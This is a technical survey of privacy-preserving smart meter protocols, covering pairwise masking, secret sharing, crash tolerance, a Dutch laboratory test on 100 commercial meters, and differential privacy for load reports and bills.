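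House A has computed 2^mask without learning the mask, so it can't send a plain sum of reading and mask, and the aggregator has to search for the total. No practical method can extract an arbitrary exponent when the numbers are full-size, but a neighbourhood's total lies in a limited range. Kursawe and colleagues calculate that 250 meters with four-byte readings produce a total of at most 40 bits. Consumption is predictable enough to narrow the range much further, to one that an ordinary computer can search. The search would take too long for a million meters, so the utility would have to run the protocol on subgroups. The aggregator can't use the search to find a single house's reading, because each message also contains a mask that the aggregator doesn't know.

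The device can add a zero-knowledge proof that its message contains the reading in the meter's signed commitment and the mask derived from its registered key. If a customer alters the reading, the check fails.

This assurance requires every house to get a fresh published value from every other house in each interval, so traffic again grows with the square of the group's size. A third protocol avoids this traffic with pairings, a more elaborate operation on elliptic curves that lets each house keep one fixed public key, but each meter has to compute a pairing for every other house. In the fourth, all houses send encrypted random numbers to a few houses that act as leaders. The leaders choose their own random numbers so that all the numbers cancel, but they can unmask everyone if they all collude.

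| Protocol | Traffic per interval for N meters | Main work per meter |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and Jacobs | About N² encrypted shares | N encryptions |
| Leaders, p of them | About N × p encrypted shares | p encryptions, or N decryptions for a leader |
| Diffie-Hellman | About N² published values | N multiplications and a few exponentiations |
| Pairings | N messages | N pairings |
| Hashed pairwise masks | N four-byte numbers | N hashes |

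### Comparing the total with a feeder meter

The search is shortest when the aggregator starts from a good guess. A feeder meter on the cable that supplies the three houses should read about 10, so the aggregator tests 10, then 9 and 11, and so on outwards. Suppose B has bypassed its meter, which now records 1 instead of 5. B's message becomes 12, and the product of the three messages leaves a remainder of 18. The search finds a match at 6, so the houses have reported four units less than the cable delivered. If the aggregator finds no match within an agreed distance, it raises an alarm.

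Demand for such a check may be considerable. The technical report version of the paper cites a privately obtained FBI report in which spot checks in one state found that 10% of smart meters had been tampered with. But two households that have broken into their meters can evade the comparison. If one reports 2 units too many and the other 2 too few, the total is still right, and together they gain if the second pays a higher price per unit.

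A household that refuses to take part reveals its own consumption to the utility. If C opts out and A and B report a total of 8, the utility can subtract that from the feeder meter's reading of 10 and learn that C used 2. Kursawe and colleagues call this perverse, since the household that cares most about privacy ends up with the least.

Settlement needs different groups, because a supplier's customers are spread across many cables. A utility could group the meters by supplier, but then every switch of supplier would require new keys. Kursawe and colleagues suggest leaving the groups fixed and estimating each supplier's consumption by regression. Suppose one group has 60 customers of supplier X and 40 of other suppliers and uses 34 units, while a second group has 30 customers of X and 70 of other suppliers and uses 37 units. Both totals fit if X's customers average 0.3 units and the others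 average 0.4. In a simulation with a million meters in a thousand groups, the method recovered the averages of two populations with negligible error in under a millisecond. Real households' consumption is less regular than in a simulation, and suppliers would have to accept charges based on estimates.

### When a meter is silent

Without C's message, the total comes out as 50 instead of 8. The difference of 42 is what C's mask should have cancelled. At full size, the error could be anything up to 4.3 billion, so the result isn't even a rough estimate.

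Larger groups hide each house better but fail more often. If each message independently has a 1% chance of being lost, all the messages from a group of 100 arrive in about 37% of intervals. Hoepman (2017) notes in *Privacy Friendly Aggregation of Smart Meter Readings, Even When Meters Crash* that such failures do happen, because of faulty meters as well as faulty communications.

One repair is for the remaining meters to reveal the numbers they share with C. A sends the aggregator 17, B sends 25, and the aggregator subtracts both from 50 to get 8. Jawurek and colleagues describe a scheme by Acs and others that recovers totals in this way. It requires an extra round of messages, and it can expose C's reading if C's message was merely late. When the 60 arrives, the aggregator already knows the whole mask, so it can add 42 to the message and get C's consumption, 2. A dishonest aggregator could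 do this on purpose by claiming that C's message never arrived. In the scheme by Acs and others, each meter also adds some random noise, which blurs what the aggregator recovers. *AggFT* (2021) addresses the problem more generally by formally defining privacy for the case where an attacker forces parts of the network to fail, and proving that its own protocol meets that definition.

**Shares that survive a crash.** Hoepman does without an aggregator and without masks. Each meter hides its reading in a formula and gives every meter in the group, itself included, one point on the resulting curve. If a group of three must survive one crash, the curve is a straight line that starts at the reading and has a random slope:

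| House | Line | Point for A (x = 1) | Point for B (x = 2) | Point for C (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 4x | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| B | 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 2 + 6x | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Sum | 10 + 12x | 22 | 34 | 46 |

A meter that receives one point on a line cannot tell where the line starts, because a line from any reading could pass through that point. Each meter adds up the points it received and broadcasts the sum. The sums also lie on a line, and any two of them determine it. Anyone who sees the sums 22 and 34 can work out that the line rises by 12 at each step and so starts at 10, the total of all the readings. If C fails before handing out its points, A and B have sums of 14 and 20, and the line starts at 8, the correct total for the two of them.

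In general, if a group of n meters must keep working after t of them crash, it uses curves that n − t points determine. Tolerating more crashes weakens the protection against collusion, because the readings are safe only if at most n − t − 2 meters pool what they know. For 100 meters, that limit is 88 if the group must tolerate 10 crashes and 58 if it must tolerate 40. The meters also exchange about n² messages, or 10,000 for a group of 100, over secure direct links.

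This simple version works only if no meter fails during a round. A meter that fails partway through sending out its points leaves the others with different sets of points. In Hoepman's full protocol, the meters exchange lists of whose points they received and add up only the points from meters that appear on every list they get. This doubles the traffic. Two surviving meters may still arrive at different totals, only one of which includes the crashed meter's reading. If they shared their totals, they could subtract one from the other to find that reading. Hoepman's privacy argument covers only the meters that don't crash. He presents the work as theoretical and built no prototype.

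**Masks that the utility can remove.** MASKER, the design by Karopoulos and colleagues, needs far less traffic. Each meter chooses a secret key and sends it, encrypted, to the utility, so that both can generate the same series of masks. The masks don't have to cancel, because the utility can subtract them. The meter sends its masked reading to a separate aggregator, which adds up the masked readings it receives and forwards the sum with a list of the meters that reported. In the example, the aggregator receives 60 from A and 90 from B and forwards 150. The utility subtracts their two masks, 57 and 85, and gets 8. C's absence doesn't affect the calculation, and a new meter can join without affecting the others.

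On a Raspberry Pi with a 700 MHz processor, masking and signing a reading took 0.05 seconds, and adding up 1,000 masked readings took 0.17 seconds. However, the utility can remove every mask. If the aggregator passes on B's message, 90, the utility can subtract B's mask, 85, to get B's reading. Karopoulos and colleagues list collusion among the threats, but their design depends on the aggregator and the utility not colluding, which is hard to guarantee if the utility owns the aggregator.

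The MASKER researchers also avoid letting sums wrap around, because they say this loses information. But Kursawe and colleagues' masks do wrap, and the total can still be recovered as long as it is below the point where the numbers wrap. Without wrapping, a very low message would reveal a low reading, so a MASKER meter discards messages that are too low or too high and tries the next mask. The researchers estimate that a message then reveals about 0.004 bits of the 4.36 bits of uncertainty about a reading, whereas with wrapping it would reveal nothing.

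**Help from a third party.** Other schemes rely on a third party, rather than the utility, to recover the total when some meters are silent. Jawurek and colleagues describe one by Erkin and Tsudik in which the meter manufacturer can compensate for silent meters. In another, by Jawurek and Kerschbaum, the meters encrypt their readings for a separate key authority. The utility adds up the encrypted readings it has received and asks the authority to decrypt the sum, proving in zero knowledge that it combined them as agreed. The authority adds noise before it answers. This works with any number of silent meters, but somebody has to run the authority, keep it available whenever the utility needs a total, and resist pressure to decrypt a single reading.

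A scheme by Chan and others needs no such institution. It puts each house in several nested groups, such as groups of one, two, four and eight houses. If house 3 of 8 fails to report, the aggregator can still add the totals for houses 1 and 2, house 4, and houses 5 to 8. House 4 is alone in its group, so only noise protects its reading, and that noise makes the total inexact.

Jawurek and colleagues compared 18 aggregation schemes in 2012, and 11 of them tolerated any number of meters failing to report. Ten of these relied on anonymous readings, an extra trusted party or noise. In the eleventh, by Li and others, the meters add up encrypted readings as they pass them along to the utility. The utility holds the decryption key, so it could read any message it intercepted.

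### Splitting readings among several authorities

The protocols so far add up readings, but some useful results need other operations. The variance of demand, which measures how widely households differ, needs the square of each reading, and a tariff with thresholds needs a comparison. Danezis, Fournet and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Meter Aggregation via Secret-Sharing*, designed and prototyped a system that computes such non-linear functions. It splits each reading into shares, one for a public storage service and one for each of a few independent authorities.

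The meter needs only a few hash computations. If it shares a key with each authority, both sides can derive that authority's share without sending anything. Suppose B's reading is 5 and the two authorities' shares are 38 and 81. The meter sends the storage service 5 − 38 − 81, which wraps to 86. This message takes no more space than the reading. The three shares add up to 205, or 5 after wrapping, and any two of them reveal nothing about the reading.

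To compute a neighbourhood total, each party adds up the shares it holds from the houses and publishes the sum. If a meter fails to report, the parties can leave out its shares and still total the other houses.

Squaring is harder, because the square of a sum contains products of shares that different parties hold. The usual technique relies on random numbers prepared in advance. A third party picks a random number, say 7, and gives the others shares of 7 and of its square, 49. To square the 5, they do the following:

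1. Each party subtracts its share of the 7 from its share of the reading. They publish the results, which add up to 5 − 7 = −2. Since the 7 is random and secret, the −2 says nothing about the reading.
2. The square of the reading is (−2 + 7)², which is (−2)² + 2 × (−2) × 7 + 49. The −2 is now public, so each party can compute its share of this expression from its shares of 7 and 49.
3. The shares add up to 4 − 28 + 49 = 25.

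The parties can keep the 25 in shares and publish only the sum of the squares for the whole neighbourhood. Each squaring needs a new random number, because using the 7 twice would reveal the difference between two readings. The third party works offline and never handles a reading, but it must still be trustworthy, since anyone who knows the 7 and sees the −2 can work out the 5. Danezis, Fournet and colleagues suggest that trusted hardware or a more powerful form of homomorphic encryption could replace it.

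The design places few demands on the meters but relies heavily on institutions. Readings stay private as long as the authorities holding the shares don't all pool them, so those authorities have to be independent in practice. In a country where one company runs the meters, the network and the data centre, someone would have to set up independent authorities.

### What the total reveals

Even a perfect protocol reveals the total, which in a small group can be nearly as informative as a reading. In a group of two, each household can subtract its own consumption from the total to get its neighbour's. Every meter in Hoepman's protocol computes the total, so when C crashes in the three-house example, A can subtract its own 3 from the total of 8 to find that B used 5. In a group of any size, a total of zero reveals that every house used nothing.

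Overlapping totals can expose a house's reading even if no single total does. Hoepman gives an example with three meters whose readings stay constant for a while, as they might overnight. With the readings used here, A and B together use 8, B and C use 7, and A and C use 5. Adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 10, which is twice B's reading. Methods for computing a total when a meter fails to report can create these overlaps, because they change which meters are in the group. If the total is 10 in one interval and 8 in the next, when C fails to report, C probably used about 2 in the first. Publishing totals only for large groups and limiting how often their membership may change reduces the risk. Adding noise to the totals can put a mathematical limit on the risk.

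A group may also have fewer real members than it appears to. Suppose the utility has invented houses B and C, with valid keys and readings that it chose itself. House A's meter exchanges keys with both and masks its reading correctly. The aggregator gets a total of 10 and subtracts the invented readings of 5 and 2 to find A's reading of 3, and it could do the same with a thousand invented houses.

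Kursawe and colleagues assume that the energy industry decides who belongs to which group, and propose that meters keep a tamper-evident log of the members so that customers can audit it. They expect utilities to be curious but unlikely to cheat in ways that others could prove. The log shows which keys were in a group, but a customer needs somebody other than the utility to confirm that each key belongs to a real house.

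## The Dutch test on 100 meters

Between 2011 and 2013, a Dutch project moved the masking protocol from simulation onto commercial electricity meters. Alliander, a grid operator with 3.3 million customers, paid for the work and hosted it in its smart meter laboratory. The manufacturer Elster supplied the meters and helped write their firmware, the software built into them. The researchers, Defend and Kursawe, worked for the European Network for Cyber Security (ENCS), a non-profit association in The Hague that Alliander helped found. They published the results in 2013 in *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, and believed that nobody had reported such tests on actual energy meters before.

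In *Elster and ENCS to Pilot Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2012), ENCS and Elster announced a pilot that would form part of Alliander's small-scale rollout of smart meters. The published tests, however, took place in the laboratory, where serial cables linked 100 meters to the central software. They show how the protocol ran on real equipment, but not how it would perform over a mobile network or a noisy power line.

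### Why the least flexible protocol won

The team began with three protocols: the hashed pairwise masks, the version in which the aggregator searches for the total, and private billing from commitments. Defend and Kursawe report that all three ran efficiently on a smart meter. Defend (2015), in *Lessons Learned from Implementing Privacy-Preserving Protocols for Smart Meters*, instead says that Danezis wrote all three in the programming language Perl and that only the hashed masks went onto meters, first four meters and later 100. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work. The project published measurements only for the hashed masks.

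The searching protocol would have been more versatile than hashed masks. With it, a meter needs only one key to belong to any number of groups, so the utility could total the same readings by substation for one purpose and by supplier for another. With hashed masks, a meter has to store a shared key for every other meter in each of its groups. Defend and Kursawe call the hashed-mask protocol the least adaptable, but they chose it because it was the easiest to fit into existing systems.

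A masked reading takes four bytes, the same as an ordinary one, so it fits in the messages meters already send. Elster's meters communicated using DLMS/COSEM, a widely used industry standard for metering. The team had to define two new messages for distributing keys, but none for the readings. The head-end system, the utility's central software for sending commands to meters and collecting their readings, needed no decryption function because it only had to add up what it received. In the searching protocol, each message consists of one or more points on an elliptic curve. If a point takes 64 bytes, as the public keys in the test did, the message is at least 16 times as long as a masked reading. *A Gentle Introduction to Privacy Enhancing Technologies & 2 Case Studies* (Danezis, 2016) mentions meter modems that run at 9,600 bits per second, and Defend and Kursawe warn that the rate can drop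 to a few bits per second on some power lines.

Defend and Kursawe also wanted meters to communicate only with the head-end system, because malware could spread between meters that contact each other. Hashed masks meet this security requirement because the head-end system collects the public keys and passes them on, and each meter then computes its masks alone. The requirement would rule out Hoepman's crash-tolerant design, in which meters exchange points over direct links.

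Billing was dropped from the test for several reasons. Fitting it into DLMS/COSEM would have required major changes, and work on its place in the legal framework was unfinished. Defend and Kursawe also struggled to find a strong use case for promoting it. They add that a billing protocol runs almost independently on each meter, so testing it on 100 meters would have revealed less than testing aggregation does.

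### What the meters could do

The Elster AS300 has a 72 MHz processor, about a tenth of the speed of the Raspberry Pi in the billing experiments. The meter took about 127 milliseconds to create a pair of keys and about 181 milliseconds to derive and store the key it shared with one other meter. Eccles and Halak's commitments took far longer on a faster processor. Elster probably used an elliptic curve, since the keys were 64 bytes long. Elliptic curves use much shorter numbers, which may partly explain the difference.

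Masking one reading took 5 milliseconds in a group of three and about 97 milliseconds in a group of 50. That is roughly 2 milliseconds for each of the other meters in the group, far slower than in the simulation by Kursawe and colleagues. Defend and Kursawe write in their conclusion that encrypting 16 values takes about 1 millisecond, but this conflicts with their own measurements. One millisecond is the time the meter needs to read out 16 values it has already masked.

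Masking in a group of 50 raised average processor load only from 30.02% to 30.11%. A one-second deadline inside the meter matters more. Every second the AS300 runs regular tasks that take 300 to 400 milliseconds. That leaves about 600 milliseconds for masking, enough for a group of about 300. If the tasks and masking together take longer than a second, the meter misses the next second, and functions such as monitoring for threshold values no longer happen in real time. One or two missed seconds every quarter of an hour would be acceptable, but Elster advised against them.

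Several limits on group size follow from the design:

| Constraint | Largest group |
|---|---|
| All public keys in one 4,000-byte message | 27 meters |
| Regular tasks and masking within one second | About 300 meters |
| Masking spread over two seconds | About 600 meters |
| Free memory at 64 bytes per public key | About 2,870 meters, in one group or several |

Only the first of these limits affected the test, and Defend and Kursawe calculated the others. In one passage they describe 27 as the maximum number of groups, but elsewhere they treat it as the maximum number of meters in a group, which fits the experiment. They had to approximate a group of 50 with two groups of 25, and they ran the full 100 meters as ten groups of ten. The largest group the whole system handled was therefore 25 meters.

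This meter model had memory to spare. The masking code added 15,608 bytes to a program of 246,084 bytes and increased working memory use by about a tenth, from 48,568 to 53,352 bytes. Keys and masked readings took another 8,174 bytes of permanent storage, leaving 183,688 bytes free. But Danezis, who had also tried the commitment protocols on much smaller 8-bit processors, names code and memory as the main bottleneck on meters. Later firmware updates could use up the spare memory, and a utility can't easily add more to an installed meter.

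### What the whole system could do

The system tests timed each command from the moment the head-end system issued it until every meter had finished. The figures are averages of ten runs, in seconds:

| Task | 3 meters | 25 meters | 50 meters (2 × 25) | 100 meters (10 × 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create key pairs | 14 | 34 | 96 | 148 |
| Collect public keys | 14 | 33 | 92 | 148 |
| Set up shared keys | 16 | 108 | 317 | 287 |
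| Read six masked values per meter | 39 | 94 | 274 | 429 |

Setting up keys took longer for 50 meters than for 100 because the work depends on the number of pairs within each group. The 50 meters were in two groups of 25, so each meter derived 24 keys, for a total of 1,200. The 100 meters were in ten groups of ten, so each derived nine keys, for a total of 900.

Defend and Kursawe attribute about 308 of the 317 seconds to the network and the head-end system, after subtracting the 9.1 seconds that one meter needs to derive 49 keys. That would be right if all the meters worked at the same time. If the head-end system served them one after another, deriving 1,200 keys at 0.18 seconds each would take about 217 seconds, so the meters' arithmetic may have caused much of the delay. The delay matters little in practice, since a group sets up its keys only when it forms or changes.

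Reading the values is different, because the utility has to do it all day. Here the overhead clearly comes from outside the protocol. The meters had already masked the values when they recorded them, and a meter needs only about a millisecond to hand over 64 bytes. Yet fetching 2,400 bytes of masked values from 100 meters took 429 seconds and about 10 megabytes of traffic. Each meter's six values cover an hour and a half, so the system could still keep up. Defend and Kursawe published no run with ordinary readings for comparison, but those have the same length and would presumably have taken about as long.

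The published measurements also don't cover lost messages or the protocol's main weakness, which is that one silent meter spoils the whole group's total. Such failures are rare on a serial cable but would be routine on a power line. Defend and Kursawe do mention a related risk. All meters must agree on the number of the interval they are masking, and a local event that triggers an extra reading on one meter could upset that agreement.

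### Managers, groups and exceptions

Persuading people took longer than the experiments. Newspapers had recently covered Craig Gentry's fully homomorphic encryption, a method for running any computation on encrypted data. Managers who had heard of it associated homomorphic encryption with gigabytes of keys and considered the idea impractical. Defend and Kursawe's first breakthrough was finding a way to explain the mathematics with Lego bricks. The second came when they could point to uses for which private aggregation served the company better than any alternative.

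Defend later drew on this experience to advise researchers to ask potential users what they would want to know if there were no privacy restrictions. The answer is usually something derived from the readings, such as a total. Researchers should then present privacy as a business advantage that gives the company lawful access to information it couldn't otherwise have, makes its data protection assessment easier, and leaves it with no private data that someone could lose or steal. Access is the strongest of these selling points, but it exists only where the law actually bars the company from seeing individual readings.

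Even a willing grid operator could not have switched completely to private aggregation. Defend and Kursawe found that too many business processes relied on individual readings, and not all of these could work with totals. They concluded that private aggregation could at best become an optional feature of the standard, for use wherever a total was enough. A utility would then run two systems side by side, and the meter could still send unmasked readings.

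The test firmware also allowed each meter to belong to only one group, while a home with solar panels might need to be in three at once: one for detecting fraud, one for its supplier and one for forecasting solar power. Elster could have changed that, but each additional group takes up memory and masking time. The first round of industry interviews had suggested that the protocol was flexible enough, but that the number of groups was the critical limit.

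Grid operators also described problems that adding up readings can't solve. Suppose one household runs a large solar farm and its neighbour an equally large cannabis plantation. The current flows directly between the two houses and may overload the line, but the total at the substation doesn't show this, because production and consumption cancel. The operator needs to know whether the flow between two meters is too large, without learning the readings. Checking this requires a comparison, which the secret-sharing design by Danezis, Fournet and colleagues can perform, but only if independent authorities hold the shares.

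If a third party may read only the meters of customers who consent, and few do, the group may be too small to hide any individual customer. The privacy gateway that German authorities proposed also raised a conflict, because it would have had to interpret the masked messages it passed on.

Masking doesn't protect customers from an operator willing to break the law. Such an operator could send out firmware that switches the masking off, or add invented meters to a group. In the test, the head-end system handed out the public keys, so the utility already controlled the list it would need to falsify to add meters. Defend and Kursawe describe possible safeguards, such as a neutral body that registers meters and certified software that alerts the customer to every firmware change, but say these are unlikely to materialise. They assume that companies mostly follow the rules but may give in to the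 temptation to misuse a large collection of readings once it exists. Masking is still useful because it removes that collection.

### What became of the standard

Defend and Kursawe considered standardisation the hardest part for a researcher. Companies that implement a standard want it to stay stable. They dislike patented technology, long lists of options, and academics who propose a slightly better protocol after the work is done. Defend and Kursawe therefore urged their colleagues to stop refining their protocols in time and settle for something that worked. Otherwise, they warned, the field would have "the perfect protocol on paper in ten years" and hundreds of millions of meters without such protection.

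This is a reason to choose the simplest protocol, and Defend advises that small firmware changes and no changes to the central system make adoption more likely. But Defend also advises that a standard has to cover every important use from the start, because it is hard to change later. Hashed masks were much better at limiting changes than at covering every important use. By 2016 Danezis was presenting a more robust alternative that works for any subset of meters, but it too depends on independent authorities, a set number of which must jointly unlock each total.

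The 2013 paper named three possible next steps: tests over mobile networks or power lines, a field trial, and inclusion in a metering standard. Defend's January 2015 timeline still ended with "Input for standardization". In July 2016, Danezis listed the ENCS work among pilots, as a test-bed deployment. No known English-language source reports a later field trial or a metering standard that adopted the protocol. Dutch documents or papers from the DLMS User Association, which maintains the standard the meters used, might report one.

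The grid operator's underlying problem persisted. *Increasing Smart Meter-Based Observability on Low-Voltage Grids* (Busscher, 2024), a Delft master's thesis, examines how operators can see more of what happens on local cables while respecting customers' privacy. Busscher defended it in November 2024, with an Alliander employee as external supervisor.

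## Load reports with differential privacy

Masks give the utility an exact total, which can expose a household to anyone who knows enough about the others. Outside records can also expose households. Asghar and colleagues give the example of a year of hourly household data released without names, alongside a list of blackouts. Each blackout interrupts consumption in the homes it hits, so matching gaps in the data to the list can show where a household lives. Differential privacy counters these risks by adding random noise to every published figure.

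### The definition and the noise it requires

Let D₁ and D₂ be two sets of readings that differ only in one household's data, and let A be the procedure that turns readings into a published result. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S]

Changing one household's data can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, which is 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and 2.72 for ε = 1. Suppose an attacker thinks a home is equally likely to have been empty or occupied. *DREAM* (Acs and Castelluccia, 2012) gives a calculation for any such yes-or-no question. By that calculation, the published result raises the attacker's chance of guessing right to at most 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 88% for ε = 2. These limits hold even if the attacker knows every other household's readings, provided households'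 data are statistically independent.

The usual way to meet the definition is the Laplace mechanism. It adds noise x with the probability density

(1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one household's reading can change the true total. The density falls by a factor of e for every distance b from the centre, so a change of Δ or less in the total changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which is e^ε.

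If 1,000 homes each use 0.2 kWh in an average half hour, their total is 200 kWh. If no home can use more than 5 kWh, the noise for ε = 1 has b = 5 and a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 kWh, which is an error of 3.5%. For a group of 50 homes the noise is still 7 kWh, because one home can still add up to 5 kWh, but the total is only 10 kWh. The error is then about 70%, so the method gives useful figures only for large groups.

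### A day of reports

Privacy losses add up across reports, so if a utility publishes a total every half hour with ε = 1, the guarantee for a whole day has ε = 48. The factor e^48 is about 7 × 10^20, so the guarantee offers no real protection. To keep the day's privacy budget at 1, the utility has to give each of the 48 reports an ε of 1/48. This raises b to 240 and the standard deviation to about 339 kWh, on a total of 200 kWh.

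This simple way of counting assumes the worst twice over: every report leaks as much as it possibly can, and a home may use 5 kWh in all 48 half hours. Relaxing either assumption reduces the noise:

| What the guarantee covers, with ε = 1 | Standard deviation of the noise in each half-hourly total |
|---|---|
| Any single half hour | 7 kWh |
| A whole day, up to 5 kWh per home in every half hour | 339 kWh |
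| The same, with a δ of 1 in 100,000 | About 130 kWh |
| A whole day, up to 40 kWh per home per day | 57 kWh |

The third row uses a weaker definition that adds a small probability, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula. This roughly means the e^ε limit can fail with that probability. The utility can then use noise with a bell-shaped distribution and take into account that 48 independent leaks rarely all support the same conclusion.

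The last row relies on a daily cap of 40 kWh per home, well above the 9.6 kWh a home in this example uses on an average day. The meters would have to cut off anything above the cap. Even then, the noise is 28% of a half-hourly total. If the utility instead publishes one total for the day, the same 57 kWh of noise is 0.6% of the 9,600 kWh total.

Protecting only single half hours keeps the noise at 7 kWh, but it guarantees little protection for a pattern that lasts hundreds of half hours, such as a family's holiday. *Differentially Private Aggregation of Distributed Time-Series with Transformation and Encryption* (Rastogi and Nath, 2009) presents a method for data in which each value resembles the one before. It represents the series as a combination of waves and adds the noise to the waves. A smooth load curve needs only a few slow waves, so there are fewer numbers to protect, but the method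 loses sharp peaks.

### Letting the meters add the noise

An aggregator that adds the noise sees the exact total first, and a single meter that adds all of it can subtract it from the published figure to recover the exact total. If each of the 1,000 meters adds enough noise to protect itself, no meter has to trust another party, but the total becomes useless. Acs and Castelluccia put the combined noise at 1,000 times that of a single meter. Independent errors partly cancel, so the factor is closer to the square root of 1,000, but that still leaves about 224 kWh of noise on a total of 200 kWh.

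In their solution, each meter adds a small share of the noise. This works because Laplace noise can be split into any number of independent pieces, each the difference between two random numbers from a gamma distribution. With 1,000 meters, the shares add up to the same 7 kWh of noise that one trusted aggregator would have added.

A single meter's share of the noise hides almost nothing, because it would be smaller than 0.01 kWh in about 99 half hours out of 100 and only occasionally large. The meters therefore also mask their noisy readings, so that the supplier sees only the noisy total. Each meter exchanges masks with a random set of other meters, chosen again every interval. If a dishonest supplier controls half of 100 meters and each meter exchanges masks with about 30 others, the chance that a given honest meter exchanges masks only with meters the supplier controls is about 2 in 100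 million.

When a meter is silent, DREAM also recovers the total more safely than if the other meters revealed the numbers they share with it. Each meter adds one more secret number to its message. Houses A and B again have masked readings of 60 and 90, and their extra numbers are 12 and 31. With sums wrapping at 100, they send 72 and 21, which add to 93. House C is silent, so in a second round A and B each send the number they share with C plus their extra number, which is 17 + 12 = 29 for A and 25 + 31 = 56 for B. The supplier subtracts both from 93 and gets 8, the correct total for A and B. It can't tell how much of the 29 or the 56 belonged to C's mask, so C's reading stays hidden even if its message arrives late.

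When a meter fails to report, its share of the noise is also missing from the total, so every meter adds somewhat more noise than it would need to if all of them reported. A supplier could also weaken the noise by overstating the group's size, because each meter would then add too little. To prevent this, Acs and Castelluccia suggest a fixed group size or a published list of certified members.

They tested the scheme on 3,000 simulated households on a November working day. With ε = 1 for each ten-minute total, the average error was 13% for random groups of 100 homes, and 7% when each group contained homes with similar daily consumption. They set the noise by the highest reading in each group and assumed everyone knew it in advance, though a real supplier would not. Over longer periods, the accumulated ε was too high to hide whether anyone was at home, even in large groups. It was much lower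 for individual appliances, and the best attack on an appliance's starting time was off by at least 1.7 hours on average.

Shi, Chan and colleagues combine shared noise with a different kind of mask in *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation of Time-Series Data*. A trusted party gives each meter and the aggregator a secret key once, choosing the keys so that they add up to zero. In each interval, the meters and the aggregator derive the same public number H from the time. A meter with key k and noisy reading x sends g^x × H^k.

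Suppose g = 2, H = 3 and we take remainders after division by 23. Three houses have the keys 3, 5 and 7 and noisy readings of 3, 5 and 2, so they send 9, 2 and 8. Exponents wrap at 11 here, so the aggregator's key is 7, which brings the sum of the four keys to 22, a multiple of 11. The aggregator computes 3^7, which leaves 2, and multiplies this by the three houses' numbers to get 288, which leaves 12. 2^10 also leaves 12, so the total is 10. The aggregator has to search for the total, as in the searching protocol by Kursawe and colleagues, but the houses never need to exchange fresh values.

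In each interval, each meter decides at random whether to add a full dose of noise or none. For 1,000 honest meters and a δ of 0.001, about seven meters add noise, and the chance that none does is at most one in a thousand. In the example of 5 kWh homes, seven doses produce a standard deviation of about 19 kWh, compared with 7 kWh for the gamma shares. If only a known fraction of the meters is honest, each meter adds noise more often, because dishonest meters may reveal their noise to the aggregator.

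Shi and colleagues estimated that encrypting a reading would take 0.6 milliseconds on a desktop computer. In their simulation, the error in the total stayed the same as the group grew, whereas it rose steadily when every participant added its own full noise. However, each simulated participant reported only a 0 or a 1, which is much simpler than a meter reading. Readings of up to 5,000 watt-hours from 1,000 homes could add up to any of five million totals. Decrypting the sum by trying every possible total, at 0.3 milliseconds each, would take 25 minutes, but a standard shortcut reduces the number of steps to about its square root, which would take less than a second. Later encryption schemes handle large numbers without this search.

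A missing message still makes the total unreadable, and everyone must repeat the trusted setup when a household joins or leaves. *Privacy-Preserving Stream Aggregation with Fault Tolerance* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2011) addresses both problems with the nested groups described earlier.

### Noise on real readings

Jelasity and Birman wrote in *Distributional Differential Privacy for Large-Scale Smart Metering* that it was still unsettled whether restricting a utility to differentially private queries was practical. A test on real data from Köstendorf, Austria, supports their caution. The data covered a year of five-minute readings from only 40 households, far too few for differential privacy, so the test treated each day of each household's readings as a separate home, which made a group of 14,052.

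With ε = 1 for the whole day of 288 totals, about half of the totals were off by 5% or less of the true load curve's amplitude. The worst error was about 45%. Smoothing the noisy curve helps without weakening privacy, because it uses only figures that are already public. Even with such improvements, a group needs thousands of meters for the curve to be reasonably useful.

The same data show how hard it is to choose Δ. One household had implausibly high readings for certain periods, and under the strict definition those readings would have determined the amount of noise for every household. Using the 95th percentile of daily consumption instead of the maximum reduced the error roughly tenfold. But one daily profile in twenty then exceeds the limit, and the ε guarantee doesn't hold for that profile unless the meter trims the excess from its reported readings. Setting a single limit on a home's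 consumption for the whole day, which helped a lot in the example of 1,000 homes, improved the Köstendorf results only slightly over treating each interval separately.

A grid operator usually needs load data for groups much smaller than thousands of homes, for example to check whether the cable under one street is overloaded. In experiments on a real low-voltage grid, even weak privacy requirements reduced the usefulness of voltage and loading calculations more than ordinary measurement errors did. The calculations also deteriorated faster than the error in the readings suggested, so a small average error in the readings does not show that noisy data is good enough for these calculations.

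Noisy totals work better for forecasting, because a supplier forecasts demand for many customers and can learn from a long history. *The Influence of Differential Privacy on Short Term Electric Load Forecasting* (2018) tested three forecasting methods on real data and reached a more favourable conclusion. It also converts ε into the risk that someone could detect a household's presence in the data, which a customer can judge more easily than an exponent.

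### Noisy bills and rebates

Even a bill's total can reveal a meter reading, so Danezis, Kohlweiss and Rial (2011) propose in *Differentially Private Billing with Rebates* that customers disguise the total by paying a random amount extra.

Their worked example is about computing rather than electricity. A provider installs 10,000 processors on the premises of a government intelligence agency and charges 12 cents per processor-hour. The agency is willing to pay for what it uses, but worries that its adversaries could learn from the bill how much computing it did on a particular day.

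One day at full capacity costs $28,800, so that is the most a single day can change the bill. Dividing by ε = 0.1 gives an average surcharge of $288,000 per bill. The agency can choose to hide shorter or longer periods:

| What the bill hides, at ε = 0.1 | Average extra cost per year, one yearly bill | Average extra cost per year, monthly bills |
|---|---|---|
| Any one hour | $12,000 | $144,000 |
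| Any one day | $288,000 | $3,456,000 |
| Any one week | $2,016,000 | More than paying for full capacity |

Running every processor all year would cost $10,512,000, and an agency that always paid this amount would reveal nothing about its use. Protecting monthly bills costs twelve times as much as protecting a single annual bill because each bill needs its own surcharge. The prices are high because the method guarantees that even an adversary who knows the agency's exact use on 364 days of the year learns very little about the remaining day.

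Because the provider must recover its costs, the surcharge can't be negative, which weakens the protection. A bill of $100,000 proves that the agency used no more than $100,000 worth of computing. If the surcharge is very small, an adversary who knows the agency's usage on every other day of the year can tell that the hidden day was idle. Danezis and colleagues accept this because they assume low use is less sensitive than high use.

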